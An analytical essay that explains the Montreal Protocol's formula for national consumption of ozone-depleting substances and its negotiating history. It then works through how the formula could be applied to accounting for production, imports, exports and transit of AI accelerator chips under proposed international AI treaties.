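# Applying the Montreal Protocol's consumption formula to trade in AI chips

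## The ozone treaty's consumption formula and why it subtracts exports

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and supply of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and eventually phases out most of them. That ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, solvents and foam-blowing agents, last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they break apart and release ozone-destroying chlorine. Governments adopted a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. They signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The first version covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine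 compounds used to fight fires. It froze the CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to half from July 1998. Later meetings added chemicals and turned most of the cuts into phase-outs. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, put the number of ratifications at 163.

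Those percentages apply to two national totals, production and consumption. The treaty gives both terms special meanings, and its definition of consumption has little to do with using substances up.

### The definitions and the arithmetic

Article 1 of the consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) with its amendments up to 2018, defines production as the amount a country makes, minus what it destroys by technologies the parties have approved, minus what its plants use up entirely as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Recycled and reused material does not count as production. The original wording, in the British foreign ministry's treaty series, FCDO (1990), deducted only the amount destroyed. Consumption has been defined since 1987 as production plus imports minus exports. Only bulk chemicals count, so trading a refrigerator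 that contains CFC does not change the total of either the exporting or the importing country.

Article 3 turns tonnes into what the treaty calls calculated levels. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations and keeps the texts, and the 1987 version, UNEP's *Article 3*, has three steps:

1. Multiply the year's production of each substance by that substance's ozone-depleting potential.
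2. Add up the results within each group of substances. Do the same, separately, for imports and for exports.
3. Add calculated production to calculated imports and subtract calculated exports.

Write *w* for a substance's ozone-depleting potential, and *p*, *m* and *x* for the tonnes of it that a country makes, imports and exports in the year. For each group, then:

calculated consumption = Σ *wp* + Σ *wm* − Σ *wx*

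There is one qualification: since 1993 a country has not been able to subtract what it exports to states outside the treaty.

The treaty weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential so that amounts of different chemicals can be added together. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), written for the US Department of Energy, explains that this is a relative scale with CFC-11 set arbitrarily at 1. CFC-12 and CFC-114 also have a value of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8, CFC-115 has 0.6, and the halons have 3, 6 and 10. The scientists advising the negotiators based the values on how well a compound survives its rise to the stratosphere and persists there, and how efficiently it then destroys ozone. Their conclusions appear in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session in Geneva. They put 1985 world output at about 340 million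 kilograms of CFC-11, 440 million of CFC-12 and 160 million of CFC-113. After weighting, the CFC-113 counts as 128 million kilograms, and the total for the three chemicals is 908 million.

These weights were never exact. The same scientists called the halon values provisional, partly because the damage a halon does depends on how much chlorine is already in the stratosphere, and the parties agreed on a value for the third halon only in May 1989. Article 2 lets the parties revise the weights as the science improves. They have also adopted a different kind of weight for hydrofluorocarbons, which came under the treaty in 2016 and harm the climate, not the ozone layer. UNEP's *Article 3* in its current form weights these by global warming potential but still calculates consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

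The five original CFCs form one group and the halons another, and a saving in one group does not offset an excess in the other. Within a group, a country can cut one chemical and use more of another, so giving up one tonne of CFC-11 allows 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. The OECD noted that this lowers the cost of the whole phase-out, because the chemicals with the easiest substitutes can go first. Another reason for a broad group was that, as scientists warned in April, a treaty that let industry replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 with CFC-114 or CFC-115 would not protect the ozone layer.

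### Three countries and a world total

An invented example shows the formula at work. Country A makes CFCs and exports many of them. Its factories turn out 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year. It ships 15 tonnes of CFC-11 and 10 of CFC-113 to country B, and 25 tonnes of CFC-11 and 15 of CFC-113 to country C. Country B makes 30 tonnes of CFC-11 itself, buys from A, and sells 10 tonnes of CFC-11 to C. Country C has no factory. With CFC-113 at 0.8, A's production comes to 100 + 40 = 140 weighted tonnes, and the full account looks like this:

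| Weighted tonnes | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (producer and exporter) | 140 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| B (makes, buys and sells) | 30 | 23 | 10 | 43 |
| C (importer only) | 0 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| World | 170 | 70 | 70 | 170 |

The three consumption figures add up to world production, as they would with any other figures. A shipment of *q* weighted tonnes lowers the exporter's consumption by *q* and raises the importer's by *q*, so shipments cancel out of the sum and only production is left. Because exports are subtracted, a traded tonne counts only toward the consumption of the country that received it, and every tonne is counted exactly once.

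Exports and imports cancel out only if both countries record the trade in the same year and with the same weight. If C's customs office misses the 12 weighted tonnes of CFC-113 from A but A still deducts them, national consumption adds up to 158 tonnes against production of 170, and no country's consumption includes the 12 tonnes that reached C's market. If a cargo sails in December and lands in January, total consumption is too low in the first year and too high by the same amount in the second. A country that never reports leaves a permanent gap in the total. The lawyers who tidied up the draft in July 1987 foresaw this last problem. In a footnote to UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), they doubted that anyone would have a figure for global consumption, since countries outside the treaty might send no data, and suggested using the total for the parties instead.

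Consumption in this sense is the net amount that a year's production and trade add to a country's supply. If a dealer in C imports 20 tonnes and stores them in a warehouse, C has consumed 20 tonnes. When the dealer sells them two years later to a local firm that fills air conditioners, the sale adds nothing to C's consumption. A country that exports more from old stocks than it makes and imports in a year has negative consumption. Emissions can come later still, because CFCs leak slowly out of equipment already in service. The modellers UNEP convened in Würzburg in April 1987 therefore had to assume delays to estimate emissions from use. In UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987), the delay is under ten years for most applications, and longer for halon fire extinguishers and rigid foam.

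The negotiators knew that supply was a stand-in for emissions. According to McDonald, less than 2 per cent of CFCs and halons escape during manufacture. The rest escapes during use, testing and disposal, among end-users too scattered to monitor. Factories and customs posts are few by comparison, which makes supply easier to monitor. Over a long enough period, supply also approximates emissions fairly well, since nearly everything that a country takes in and does not destroy eventually leaks out.

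### Why production has its own limit

Suppose the treaty now halves total production and total consumption, with every country taking the same percentage cut. A may produce 70 weighted tonnes and consume 40. B may produce 15 and consume 21.5. C, which produces nothing, may consume 23.5. The production limits and the consumption limits each add up to 85 because the baseline totals were equal.

With a production limit alone, A could make its 70 tonnes and keep them all. A's own users would lose 10 of their 80 tonnes, while its customers in B and C would lose everything they had bought from A. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that a delegate raised this concern at the Vienna session of February 1987, saying that small countries might face higher prices or shortages if producing nations held back exports to look after their own consumers. Under the consumption limit,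 A may keep only 40 tonnes, so if it makes all 70, it must export at least 30, half of what it exported before.

A consumption limit alone has a different weakness. A's home market shrinks to 40 tonnes, but its factories may also make as much as foreigners will buy. If all those foreigners have consumption limits of their own, world production still cannot exceed 85 tonnes, because national consumption adds up to world production. So once every country has a consumption limit, adding a production limit does not protect the ozone layer any further. It only determines which countries keep the shrinking business. Without it, A's factories could undersell B's and take over all 15 tonnes of B's output. OECD gives much the same reason for having two limits. After a strong debate over whether to regulate production or consumption, the negotiators chose both, so that the commercial advantage would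 not go disproportionately to any one region. The production limit does help the ozone layer while some countries are not yet under a consumption limit. Developing countries with low consumption had a ten-year delay, and without a production limit a factory in A could have grown along with their demand.

Exporting therefore lowers A's consumption but not its production. An importer like C, which produces nothing, effectively has to limit only its imports minus its exports. Its production baseline is zero, so on a plain reading of the text it could not open a factory without acquiring production rights from someone else. The April negotiators had considered a softer, bracketed rule that would have let developing countries without CFC plants make the chemicals themselves, or have another party make them, up to the level of their permitted imports.

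Two exceptions loosen the production limit. The first lets producers exceed it to supply the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, so that those countries have no reason to build their own plants. At the freeze, this allowance was 10 per cent of 1986 production. In the example, A could make 154 tonnes instead of 140, but its consumption limit stayed at 80, so it had to export the additional 14. According to the OECD, the allowance was 15 per cent at the later stages. It continued after developed countries phased out CFCs in 1996, and under the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* it shrank in steps from 2003 and reached zero in 2010. The second exception lets one party transfer part of its production limit to another, provided that their combined output stays within their combined limits and both notify the treaty's secretariat. It was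 meant to let a company close a plant that had become too small to be profitable and concentrate production in another country. The treaty allows transfers of consumption limits only for one class of substitute chemicals, and only from developed countries whose CFC consumption was already low in 1989.

### How the negotiators arrived at the formula

The main parties to the talks wanted international controls that resembled their own laws. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway had taken similar steps. These countries wanted international controls on how CFCs were used. The European Community had capped its capacity to produce CFCs and wanted the rest of the world to do the same. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not settle which approach to adopt.

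A workshop at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986 discussed the alternatives, and UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises the papers. The economist David Pearce argued for the Community's ceiling on capacity because it lets prices rise, so that the remaining CFCs go to the uses people value most, and because a regulator has only a few producers to watch. The objections were mostly that the ceiling left room for production to grow. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute estimated that a ceiling at existing capacity would commit the atmosphere to about 11 parts per billion of chlorine by 2075, against 14 with no controls and 7 if production stayed at its 1984 level. The Community exported about a third of its output, so the ceiling could constrain it more or less than it appeared to, depending on what happened to those exports. If the Community cut exports,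 production would fall further below capacity and its own users would be unaffected for years. If it cut them as production neared the ceiling, countries without plants would pay more. Another participant expected the Community to give up low-value uses at home first and keep exporting for high-value uses.

Global emissions of CFCs equal production after a delay, but trade means this does not hold for a single country, and a treaty has to place its obligations on countries. Sweden's paper, by Ingrid Kokeritz, therefore proposed to limit each country's "net use", defined as its production plus imports minus exports, including the CFCs inside traded products. Kokeritz argued that responsibility lies with those who use CFCs or build them into goods, because they decide how much escapes and producers only respond to their demand. A rich country that imports all its CFCs therefore has as much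 reason to cut as one that makes them. Some participants took "use" to mean rules on particular applications, and someone suggested "consumption" as the less ambiguous word. Canada made a third proposal, a global limit on emissions divided among nations by population and national product, and its national figure also took account of imports and exports.

Two formal drafts followed that winter. UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons Submitted by the US* (1986) would have frozen each party's "aggregate annual emissions" at the 1986 level. UNEP's *USSR Proposal for Article II* (1986) started with a limit on world production and derived each country's maximum annual consumption from it.

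By February 1987 the choice had narrowed to two formulas. "Production and imports" left out exports. "Adjusted production", which Egypt's delegate attributed to the Americans, was production plus imports, minus exports and any amount recycled or destroyed. The Community still favored controlling production and called adjusted production too complicated to implement effectively. It would accept a production freeze for countries with factories and an import freeze for countries without them. Most of the other experts who answered the chairman's question wanted limits on emissions or on adjusted production. Egypt thought adjusted production deserved further study, and in April Switzerland said it preferred that formula. A delegate from a developing country said that every term in the formula except imports was zero for his country.

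In the three-country example, adding production and imports gives 140 tonnes for A, 53 for B and 47 for C. The total of 240 counts the 70 tonnes in trade twice, once in the country that made them and again in the country that imported them. Subtracting exports leaves C's figure unchanged but lowers A's to 80. If A had to halve 140, it could do so by ending all 60 tonnes of exports and cutting supply to its own users by only 10. If it had to halve 80, it would have to cut supply to its own users by 40, and ending exports would not help.

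For the Community, which exported a third of its output, adjusted production would therefore have put the whole cut on European users. It would also have opened the Community's export markets to competitors, since exports would not count against any producer's limit. A limit on production alone would instead have hurt the Americans. They had already given up most aerosol uses, the easiest ones to lose, while other countries, McDonald observed, could meet the early cuts simply by restricting aerosols. An American firm could have won a new foreign customer only by taking CFCs away from refrigeration, foam or electronics at home. Each side preferred the formula that suited its interests, but that need not have been cynical, and the papers contain real arguments on both sides. The Community's delegate made the best one in April: "What was not produced, could not be emitted". Limits on supply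 also work through prices and need figures from only a few companies. Italy's delegate thought it an advantage that the Community's scheme included no verification measures. Sweden replied that a treaty should address every country's responsibility to use less.

The deduction for destroyed CFCs caused a smaller dispute. In February, one expert objected that the deduction was misleading because no technology existed for destroying used CFCs. Another replied that credit for destruction would encourage someone to invent one. The final treaty includes the deduction, but in its definition of production.

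The compromise came in stages. At the Geneva session in April, the Community said that it was seeking common ground by having every country control both production and imports, and that it would have extreme difficulty moving any further towards consumption control. By the end of the session, a working group under Essam Hawas of Egypt had combined the Swedish and Community proposals into a single text. It would first freeze production and imports, and later cut production and consumption each by a percentage still to be agreed. It measured consumption as production plus imports, minus exports and amounts destroyed. The July draft kept this sequence and filled in the numbers. Production and imports would freeze after one year, and production and consumption would each be limited to 80 per cent of 1986 levels after four years and 50 per cent after eight or ten. Negotiators in Montreal dropped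 the import freeze in September, and the signed treaty limits consumption from the first stage onwards. The Community kept its production limit. Its member states also won the right to meet their consumption limits jointly, so they do not have to balance CFC shipments between, for example, France and Belgium.

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip or package of chips built for the heavy parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. People propose limiting accelerators because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of them, and because a government can count hardware more easily than it can inspect software. A few places make nearly all accelerators and most countries import the ones they use, as was true of CFCs in 1986.

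## Deciding what counts as a chip produced, imported or exported

The entries in the Montreal formula were fairly obvious for CFCs, because a tonne of CFC-11 is the same in a factory as in a warehouse and exists from the moment a plant makes it. They are harder to define for AI accelerators, which differ greatly in speed from model to model, may pass through plants in several countries before they are complete, and usually reach their users inside larger machines. An agreement would have to settle what one unit is, which manufacturing step counts as production, and whether an accelerator inside a server still counts as traded. Drafts of AI treaties cover the unit at some length. The ozone rules offer some guidance on the other two points, but applying them to chips requires inferences that are not in the drafts.

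### A unit for computing power

The simplest unit is one chip, since anyone with a packing list can check the count. But 10,000 old accelerators would count the same as 10,000 new ones several times as fast, so if the count were capped, buyers would order the fastest model they could get. A manufacturer could also halve the count by putting two processors into one package. The ozone negotiators had a similar problem with tonnes, which they solved by weighting each substance by its ozone-depleting potential.

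For chips the obvious weight is speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count in H100-equivalents. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, plays the part in their draft that CFC-11 plays in the ozone treaty. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. They also express it as a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,824, TPP being the measure in US export rules:

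TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the calculation includes a factor of 2. The H100 does 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

A hypothetical accelerator that does 300 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. Dividing that by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives a weight of 0.303. A country that imports 10,000 H100s and 10,000 of these accelerators has imported 20,000 chips, or 13,033 H100-equivalents.

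Because the formula multiplies speed by the number of bits, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Many accelerators speed up by roughly that much, so the choice of number format barely affects their score. For other chips, an agreement has to say which format counts, and the drafts differ. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines operations as 32-bit, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations as their standard. The formula also uses the "non-sparse" speed, which excludes a shortcut for skipping multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that includes the shortcut, so an agreement could not simply rely on advertised figures.

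The biggest weakness of this weight is that it leaves out memory. An AI model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that practical training capacity also depends on how quickly a chip can access its memory and exchange data with other chips. They would still use plain speed as the main trigger for regulation and keep the other measures, which are complex and variable, for secondary checks. Scher and colleagues agree that speed matters most, but their definition of a large cluster also includes a memory test, set at 1,280 gigabytes for 16 H100s, or 80 gigabytes each.

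If the invented accelerator has 120 gigabytes of memory, it counts as 0.3 of an H100 by speed and 1.5 by memory. Under a ceiling set in TPP, a buyer who mainly wants to run existing AI models could therefore get about five times as much memory as with H100s for the same amount of TPP, and manufacturers would presumably start designing chips for such buyers. An agreement could instead give each chip model the larger of its two ratios. The weights could still be summed, but a slow chip with a lot of memory would count for more than its value in training. Which error is worse depends on whether governments want to limit only the training of new AI models or also the running of finished ones.

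Giving a low weight to chips built only for running models would make sense only if manufacturers deliberately made future ones bad at training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a few current examples, including Amazon's Inferentia, but warns that owners could probably repurpose them for training.

Governments would learn less from even a good weight than they do from an ozone-depleting potential. A kilogram of CFC-11 does about the same damage whoever releases it, whereas an accelerator's effect depends on its owner's software and on how many other chips it is connected to. Ten thousand H100s in one building can train a model that ten thousand in separate offices could not, at least with ordinary methods, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips each year. H100-equivalents therefore measure how much computing capacity a country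 takes in, which is less closely related to danger than the supply of CFCs was, because nearly all CFCs eventually leaked out.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Data reporting instructions and guidelines* tell countries to report unweighted tonnes of each substance, and the secretariat applies the weights. For chips, countries would report how many of each model they made, imported and exported, and a central office would keep the table of weights. The office could then correct an imperfect weight and recalculate past years.

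Central weighting would also keep small discrepancies out of the totals. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI proposal on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the H100 at 990 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 15,840. The difference of 0.1 per cent hardly matters for a cluster of 16 chips, but if an exporter used one figure and an importer the other for a million H100s, about 1,000 H100-equivalents would not cancel out.

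### Booking a chip only once

Several plants help make an accelerator. One prints the circuits of the main processor onto a silicon wafer, which is then cut into dies. Others make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor. A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a single component, which is tested and later installed in a server. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow all of these steps, starting with fabrication. Inspectors can look at the same chip three times without harm, but an account of production and trade must count each chip as produced only once.

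Suppose a chip counts as produced when a packaged accelerator passes its tests. A plant in Arizona makes the dies for a hypothetical batch of 1,000 accelerators, each with one die and a weight of 1. A plant in Taiwan packages and tests the accelerators, which are then shipped to the United States for use. The United States records no production and 1,000 imports, so its consumption is 1,000. Taiwan records 1,000 produced and 1,000 exported, so its consumption is zero.

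Now suppose that officials also count the dies as chips produced when they are made in Arizona, and count trade in dies as trade in chips. The United States has produced 1,000, exported 1,000 and imported 1,000, so its consumption is still 1,000. But Taiwan has imported 1,000 dies, produced 1,000 accelerators and exported 1,000 accelerators, so the formula gives it a consumption of 1,000 chips that do not exist.

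| What officials book | US production | US consumption | Taiwan production | Taiwan consumption | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Dies and finished accelerators | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Dies only, loose or packaged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The double counting would do harm even if it recurred every year. If governments set Taiwan's ceiling at half of a baseline that included the 1,000 nonexistent chips, Taiwan could later stop this packaging work and import 500 real accelerators instead.

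A similar problem arose under the ozone treaty, because some controlled chemicals are raw materials for others. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, was used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12. Such feedstock does not count as production, and when it crosses a border, the Ozone Secretariat leaves it out of the consumption of both the exporter and the importer. Treating dies as feedstock counts the Arizona batch correctly. The 1,000 dies are excluded from US production, US exports and Taiwanese imports, and only the finished accelerators are counted.

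The treaty can ignore feedstock because manufacturing completely transforms it. Once carbon tetrachloride has become CFC-11, none of it is left to reach the stratosphere. That reason does not apply to a die, which goes into the package whole and later does the computing. Deducting the die is safe only if the packaged accelerator is counted separately. If a die leaves Arizona as "feedstock" and goes to a packaging plant that reports nothing, the deduction removes a working accelerator from the account.

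A die could therefore be deducted only if it were matched to a finished accelerator or to a record of its destruction. The ozone reporting forms provide about half of what this would require. Countries are not allowed to deduct feedstock themselves. They report total production and list feedstock in a separate column, importing countries report how much they bought as feedstock, and the Ozone Secretariat subtracts it. For dies, the central office could compare the number that left the wafer plants with the number that reached packaging plants, and ask about any difference.

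An agreement could also count a chip as produced where its die is made, regardless of where it is packaged, as in the last row of the table. This doesn't change any country's consumption, but it attributes the production to the United States instead of Taiwan, which matters if the agreement also limits production. There is a decent case for this rule, because there may be few enough die factories for inspectors to count everything that leaves them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make all the logic dies for AI chips, though it calls the figure speculative.

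It is hard to decide how much a bare die should count, because some accelerators contain two, some dies fail their tests, and the speed of the final product depends on what the manufacturer does with them. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell what a chip can do from its outward appearance, and they list large amounts of HBM, which is joined to the die only at packaging, among the features that identify current AI chips. It therefore seems better to count finished accelerators and use the number of dies as a cross-check, even if that means monitoring more plants.

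### Accelerators inside servers

The ozone account leaves out chemicals inside manufactured products "to avoid double-counting", according to an older set of the Ozone Secretariat's *Data reporting forms*. Suppose a refrigerator factory in country A buys a kilogram of CFC-12 from a local plant. A's consumption has included that kilogram since the plant made it. If the factory sells the refrigerator to country B, and B records the CFC-12 as an import, the same kilogram counts in both countries.

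When country A exports a refrigerator to country B, Kokeritz's "net use" proposal would let A subtract the CFC inside it from A's consumption. But customs officers everywhere would then need to know how much CFC is in each refrigerator and car air conditioner. Leaving products out of the formula spares them that work, though it counts the CFC as A's consumption even when the cooling takes place in B.

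A server is a manufactured product on any ordinary reading, with its own general-purpose processors, power supplies and cooling. If governments copied the ozone definition word for word, an accelerator would drop out of the trade figures once it was installed in a server. The gap would be very large, because data-centre accelerators work only when installed in a server, and many buyers order complete servers. The biggest systems are sold as a single product. Scher and colleagues cite Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 accelerators, as examples of large clusters. A country that bought only systems like these would be recorded as importing no accelerators.

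The arguments for excluding ozone-depleting substances contained in products are also weaker for AI chips. Nothing is counted twice if the buyer and seller both record the accelerators inside every server and nobody records server assembly as production. A firm that imports eight loose accelerators and exports one server containing them adds eight to its country's imports and eight to its exports. Counting accelerators is also easier than measuring the gas in refrigerators. The accelerators in an eight-GPU server cost around $250,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give (about $500,000 for 16 H100s), so the seller knows how many there are.

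The ozone rules' treatment of mixtures is a better model for servers than the product exclusion. The definition of a controlled substance includes substances in mixtures, and many refrigerants are blends. R-410A, for example, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125. A country may report 10 tonnes of R-410A, and the Ozone Secretariat then uses a list of blend compositions to record 5 tonnes of each ingredient. The office that keeps the chip weights could keep a similar list of server models, counting a server with eight H100s as eight H100-equivalents. This list would be less reliable, because a blend has a fixed composition while the same server model may leave the factory with eight accelerators, four or none. Exporters would therefore have to declare the number installed.

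A trade account needs a minimum capacity for each chip, or customs offices would have to count the graphics chips in laptops and game consoles. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they use the combined capacity of a cluster, whatever it consists of. That does not work at a border, because customs officers cannot tell from a crate of ten accelerators how large a cluster they will join. If the minimum were one H100-equivalent, buyers could import any number of the invented accelerators, at 0.303 each, without recording them. A much lower minimum, combined with a description of data-centre hardware, would include them and still exclude nearly all household devices. For chips below the minimum, something like the Montreal Protocol's exclusion for products is reasonable.

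### What the AI treaty drafts count

Most of the drafts cover where accelerators are and what their owners do with them. Miotti's 2023 treaty caps the computation used to train a model and requires each state to report the amounts and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware. The MIRI drafts are much more detailed. In the November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues, every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared. Each country must submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to transfer AI chips, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice. This version requires the inspectors' organisation to approve the transfer, whereas the earlier one on the If Anyone Builds It website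 only required that inspectors be able to watch it.

The threshold of 16 is a compromise. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which their draft requires monitoring, and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. A threshold below 16 would make secret training even harder, but inspectors would have to search for smaller clusters. In his August 2025 talk, Scher had put the threshold at eight.

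Other proposals set far higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One, which it attributes to Miotti, starts licensing or monitoring at 10¹⁷ operations per second, and one by Aguirre starts at 10¹⁸. At the H100's 16-bit speed, these come to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Such thresholds suit a register of data centres, but a trade account also has to include smaller lots, such as twelve accelerators imported for an office.

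The draft by Scher and colleagues treats new chips separately. Inspectors would follow them from fabrication until they are installed in a declared cluster, and production would halt at any plant where this is not feasible. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on keeping open the option to restrain AI, builds on this design and proposes tracking production so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry, chain-of-custody records and production quotas.

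Some proposals also restrict exports. One tool in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is a shared list of countries to which AI chips could be exported only with a licence from an international authority. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would stop members from selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that have not passed an international safeguards check. Both proposals limit which countries can receive chips, but neither sets an annual quantity for countries that qualify.

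This literature mostly cites the Montreal Protocol as a general precedent. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act after ratifying the Protocol, as an example of a government binding its private firms to keep an international commitment. In his talk, Scher used the treaty to argue that regulating a whole industry is not a crazy idea, but he noted that far more is at stake commercially in AI, contrasting a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a market's size against a company's share value. Scher's own rough estimate was that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews how treaties end, including the Protocol, and finds that none of them specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would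 lapse.

The chip articles in Miotti's 2023 treaty and the two MIRI drafts contain no rule that subtracts a country's exports from its production and imports. Such a rule would be of little use in them. The MIRI drafts, for example, set no national ceiling that would require a figure for national consumption. Sales between members have a presumption of approval, so a member may import as many accelerators as it can buy, provided that the large clusters are in declared facilities.

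The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow its governing council, initially the United States and China, to limit the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no country builds up spare capacity for a sudden breakout. As with CFCs, a limit on production alone would let a producing country keep everything it makes. To divide the total among countries, the council would need something like the Montreal formula. It could get most of the data from the draft's production monitoring, which counts the chips made, and its transfer notices, which record imports and exports.

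Such an account would also be technically easier than much of what these proposals contain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation, and finds that they rely on technology that is not ready for the job, such as metering built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. The Montreal formula would require factories, shippers and customs offices to count accelerators and record their model numbers correctly.

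## Accounting for assembly, re-export and transit

Many accelerators cross two or three borders between the plant that packages them and the data centre that uses them. One made in Taiwan may go to a server factory in Mexico and then to Texas. Another may change ships at a port without being unpacked. The Montreal formula works for such journeys if the countries along the route agree on which of them imported and which exported the chips. If they disagree, the same accelerator may count towards two countries' consumption, or towards no country's.

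### The ozone rule for countries in the middle

In 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a rule that separates transit from re-export, recorded in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/14*. In transit, which the decision calls transshipment, goods only pass through one country on their way to another. The country of origin reports an export, the country of final destination reports an import, and the country in the middle reports nothing. In re-export, the middle country imports the goods and exports them later. The decision treats this as two transactions, so the country of origin reports an export to the middle country, the middle country reports an import and then an export, and the country of final destination reports an import.

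The decision does not say how to tell transit from re-export. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a feasibility study for the parties by the think tank Chatham House and the Environmental Investigation Agency, offers a working definition. Goods in transit never leave the port, the railway wagon or a designated bonded warehouse, which is a store under customs control where importers can keep goods without paying duty. Re-exported goods have entered a country that their import documents named as the final destination. A firm may store them there for some time, repackage them or process them before sending them on.

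A middle country that keeps nothing has a consumption of zero whether the goods are in transit or re-exported. Transit leaves its figures unchanged, and re-export adds and subtracts the same quantity. The distinction does affect who has to keep records. The parties restated the rule almost word for word in 1997, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/34*, presumably because some of them were still getting it wrong. Nine years later, Brack and colleagues thought it likely that countries often ignored the distinction and that some re-exports went unrecorded because officials took them for transit. The terms add to the confusion, since some customs services use "transshipment" for a move from ship to ship inside a port and "transit" for a journey across the country.

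The term "country of origin" could also cause confusion, because in the ozone decision it means the country a shipment set out from, while in tariff law it means the country that made the goods. Governments argue about how much work a factory must do before its product counts as local. *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (Lee, 2026) reports that the United States is pressing Mexico to tighten these rules for AI hardware, to limit the use of components from outside North America, particularly from China. The outcome may change the duty on a server, but it should not change the consumption account. When a server leaves a Mexican factory for Texas, Mexico exports the accelerators inside it, whoever made them.

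### A thousand accelerators and five countries

Decision IV/14 was not written for chips, so applying it to accelerators is an inference. In this hypothetical example, Taiwan makes 1,000 accelerators in one year, each with a weight of 1. It exports 600 to Mexico, 300 to the United States and 100 to Malaysia. Factories in Mexico install their 600 in servers, and Mexico exports 590 of these accelerators to the United States inside the finished servers. A dealer in Malaysia re-exports 40 to China. Every country counts the accelerators inside servers, and none counts server assembly as production.

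| Hypothetical accelerators | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mexico | 0 | 600 | 590 | 10 |
| United States | 0 | 890 | 0 | 890 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| China | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,630 | 1,630 | 1,000 |

The countries record 1,630 imports of 1,000 accelerators, but their consumption still adds up to 1,000. Taiwan does not need to know that most of the chips it sold to Mexico would end up in the United States, because Taiwan reports the shipment to Mexico and Mexico reports the shipment to the United States. Mexico's consumption is 10 whether the chips it keeps are running, in storage or broken.

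Now suppose the 100 accelerators are instead in transit to India and only change ships at a Malaysian port. Taiwan reports an export of 100 to India, India reports an import of 100, and Malaysia reports nothing. Malaysia's consumption falls from 60 to zero, China's falls from 40 to zero because the dealer has nothing to re-export, and India's rises to 100.

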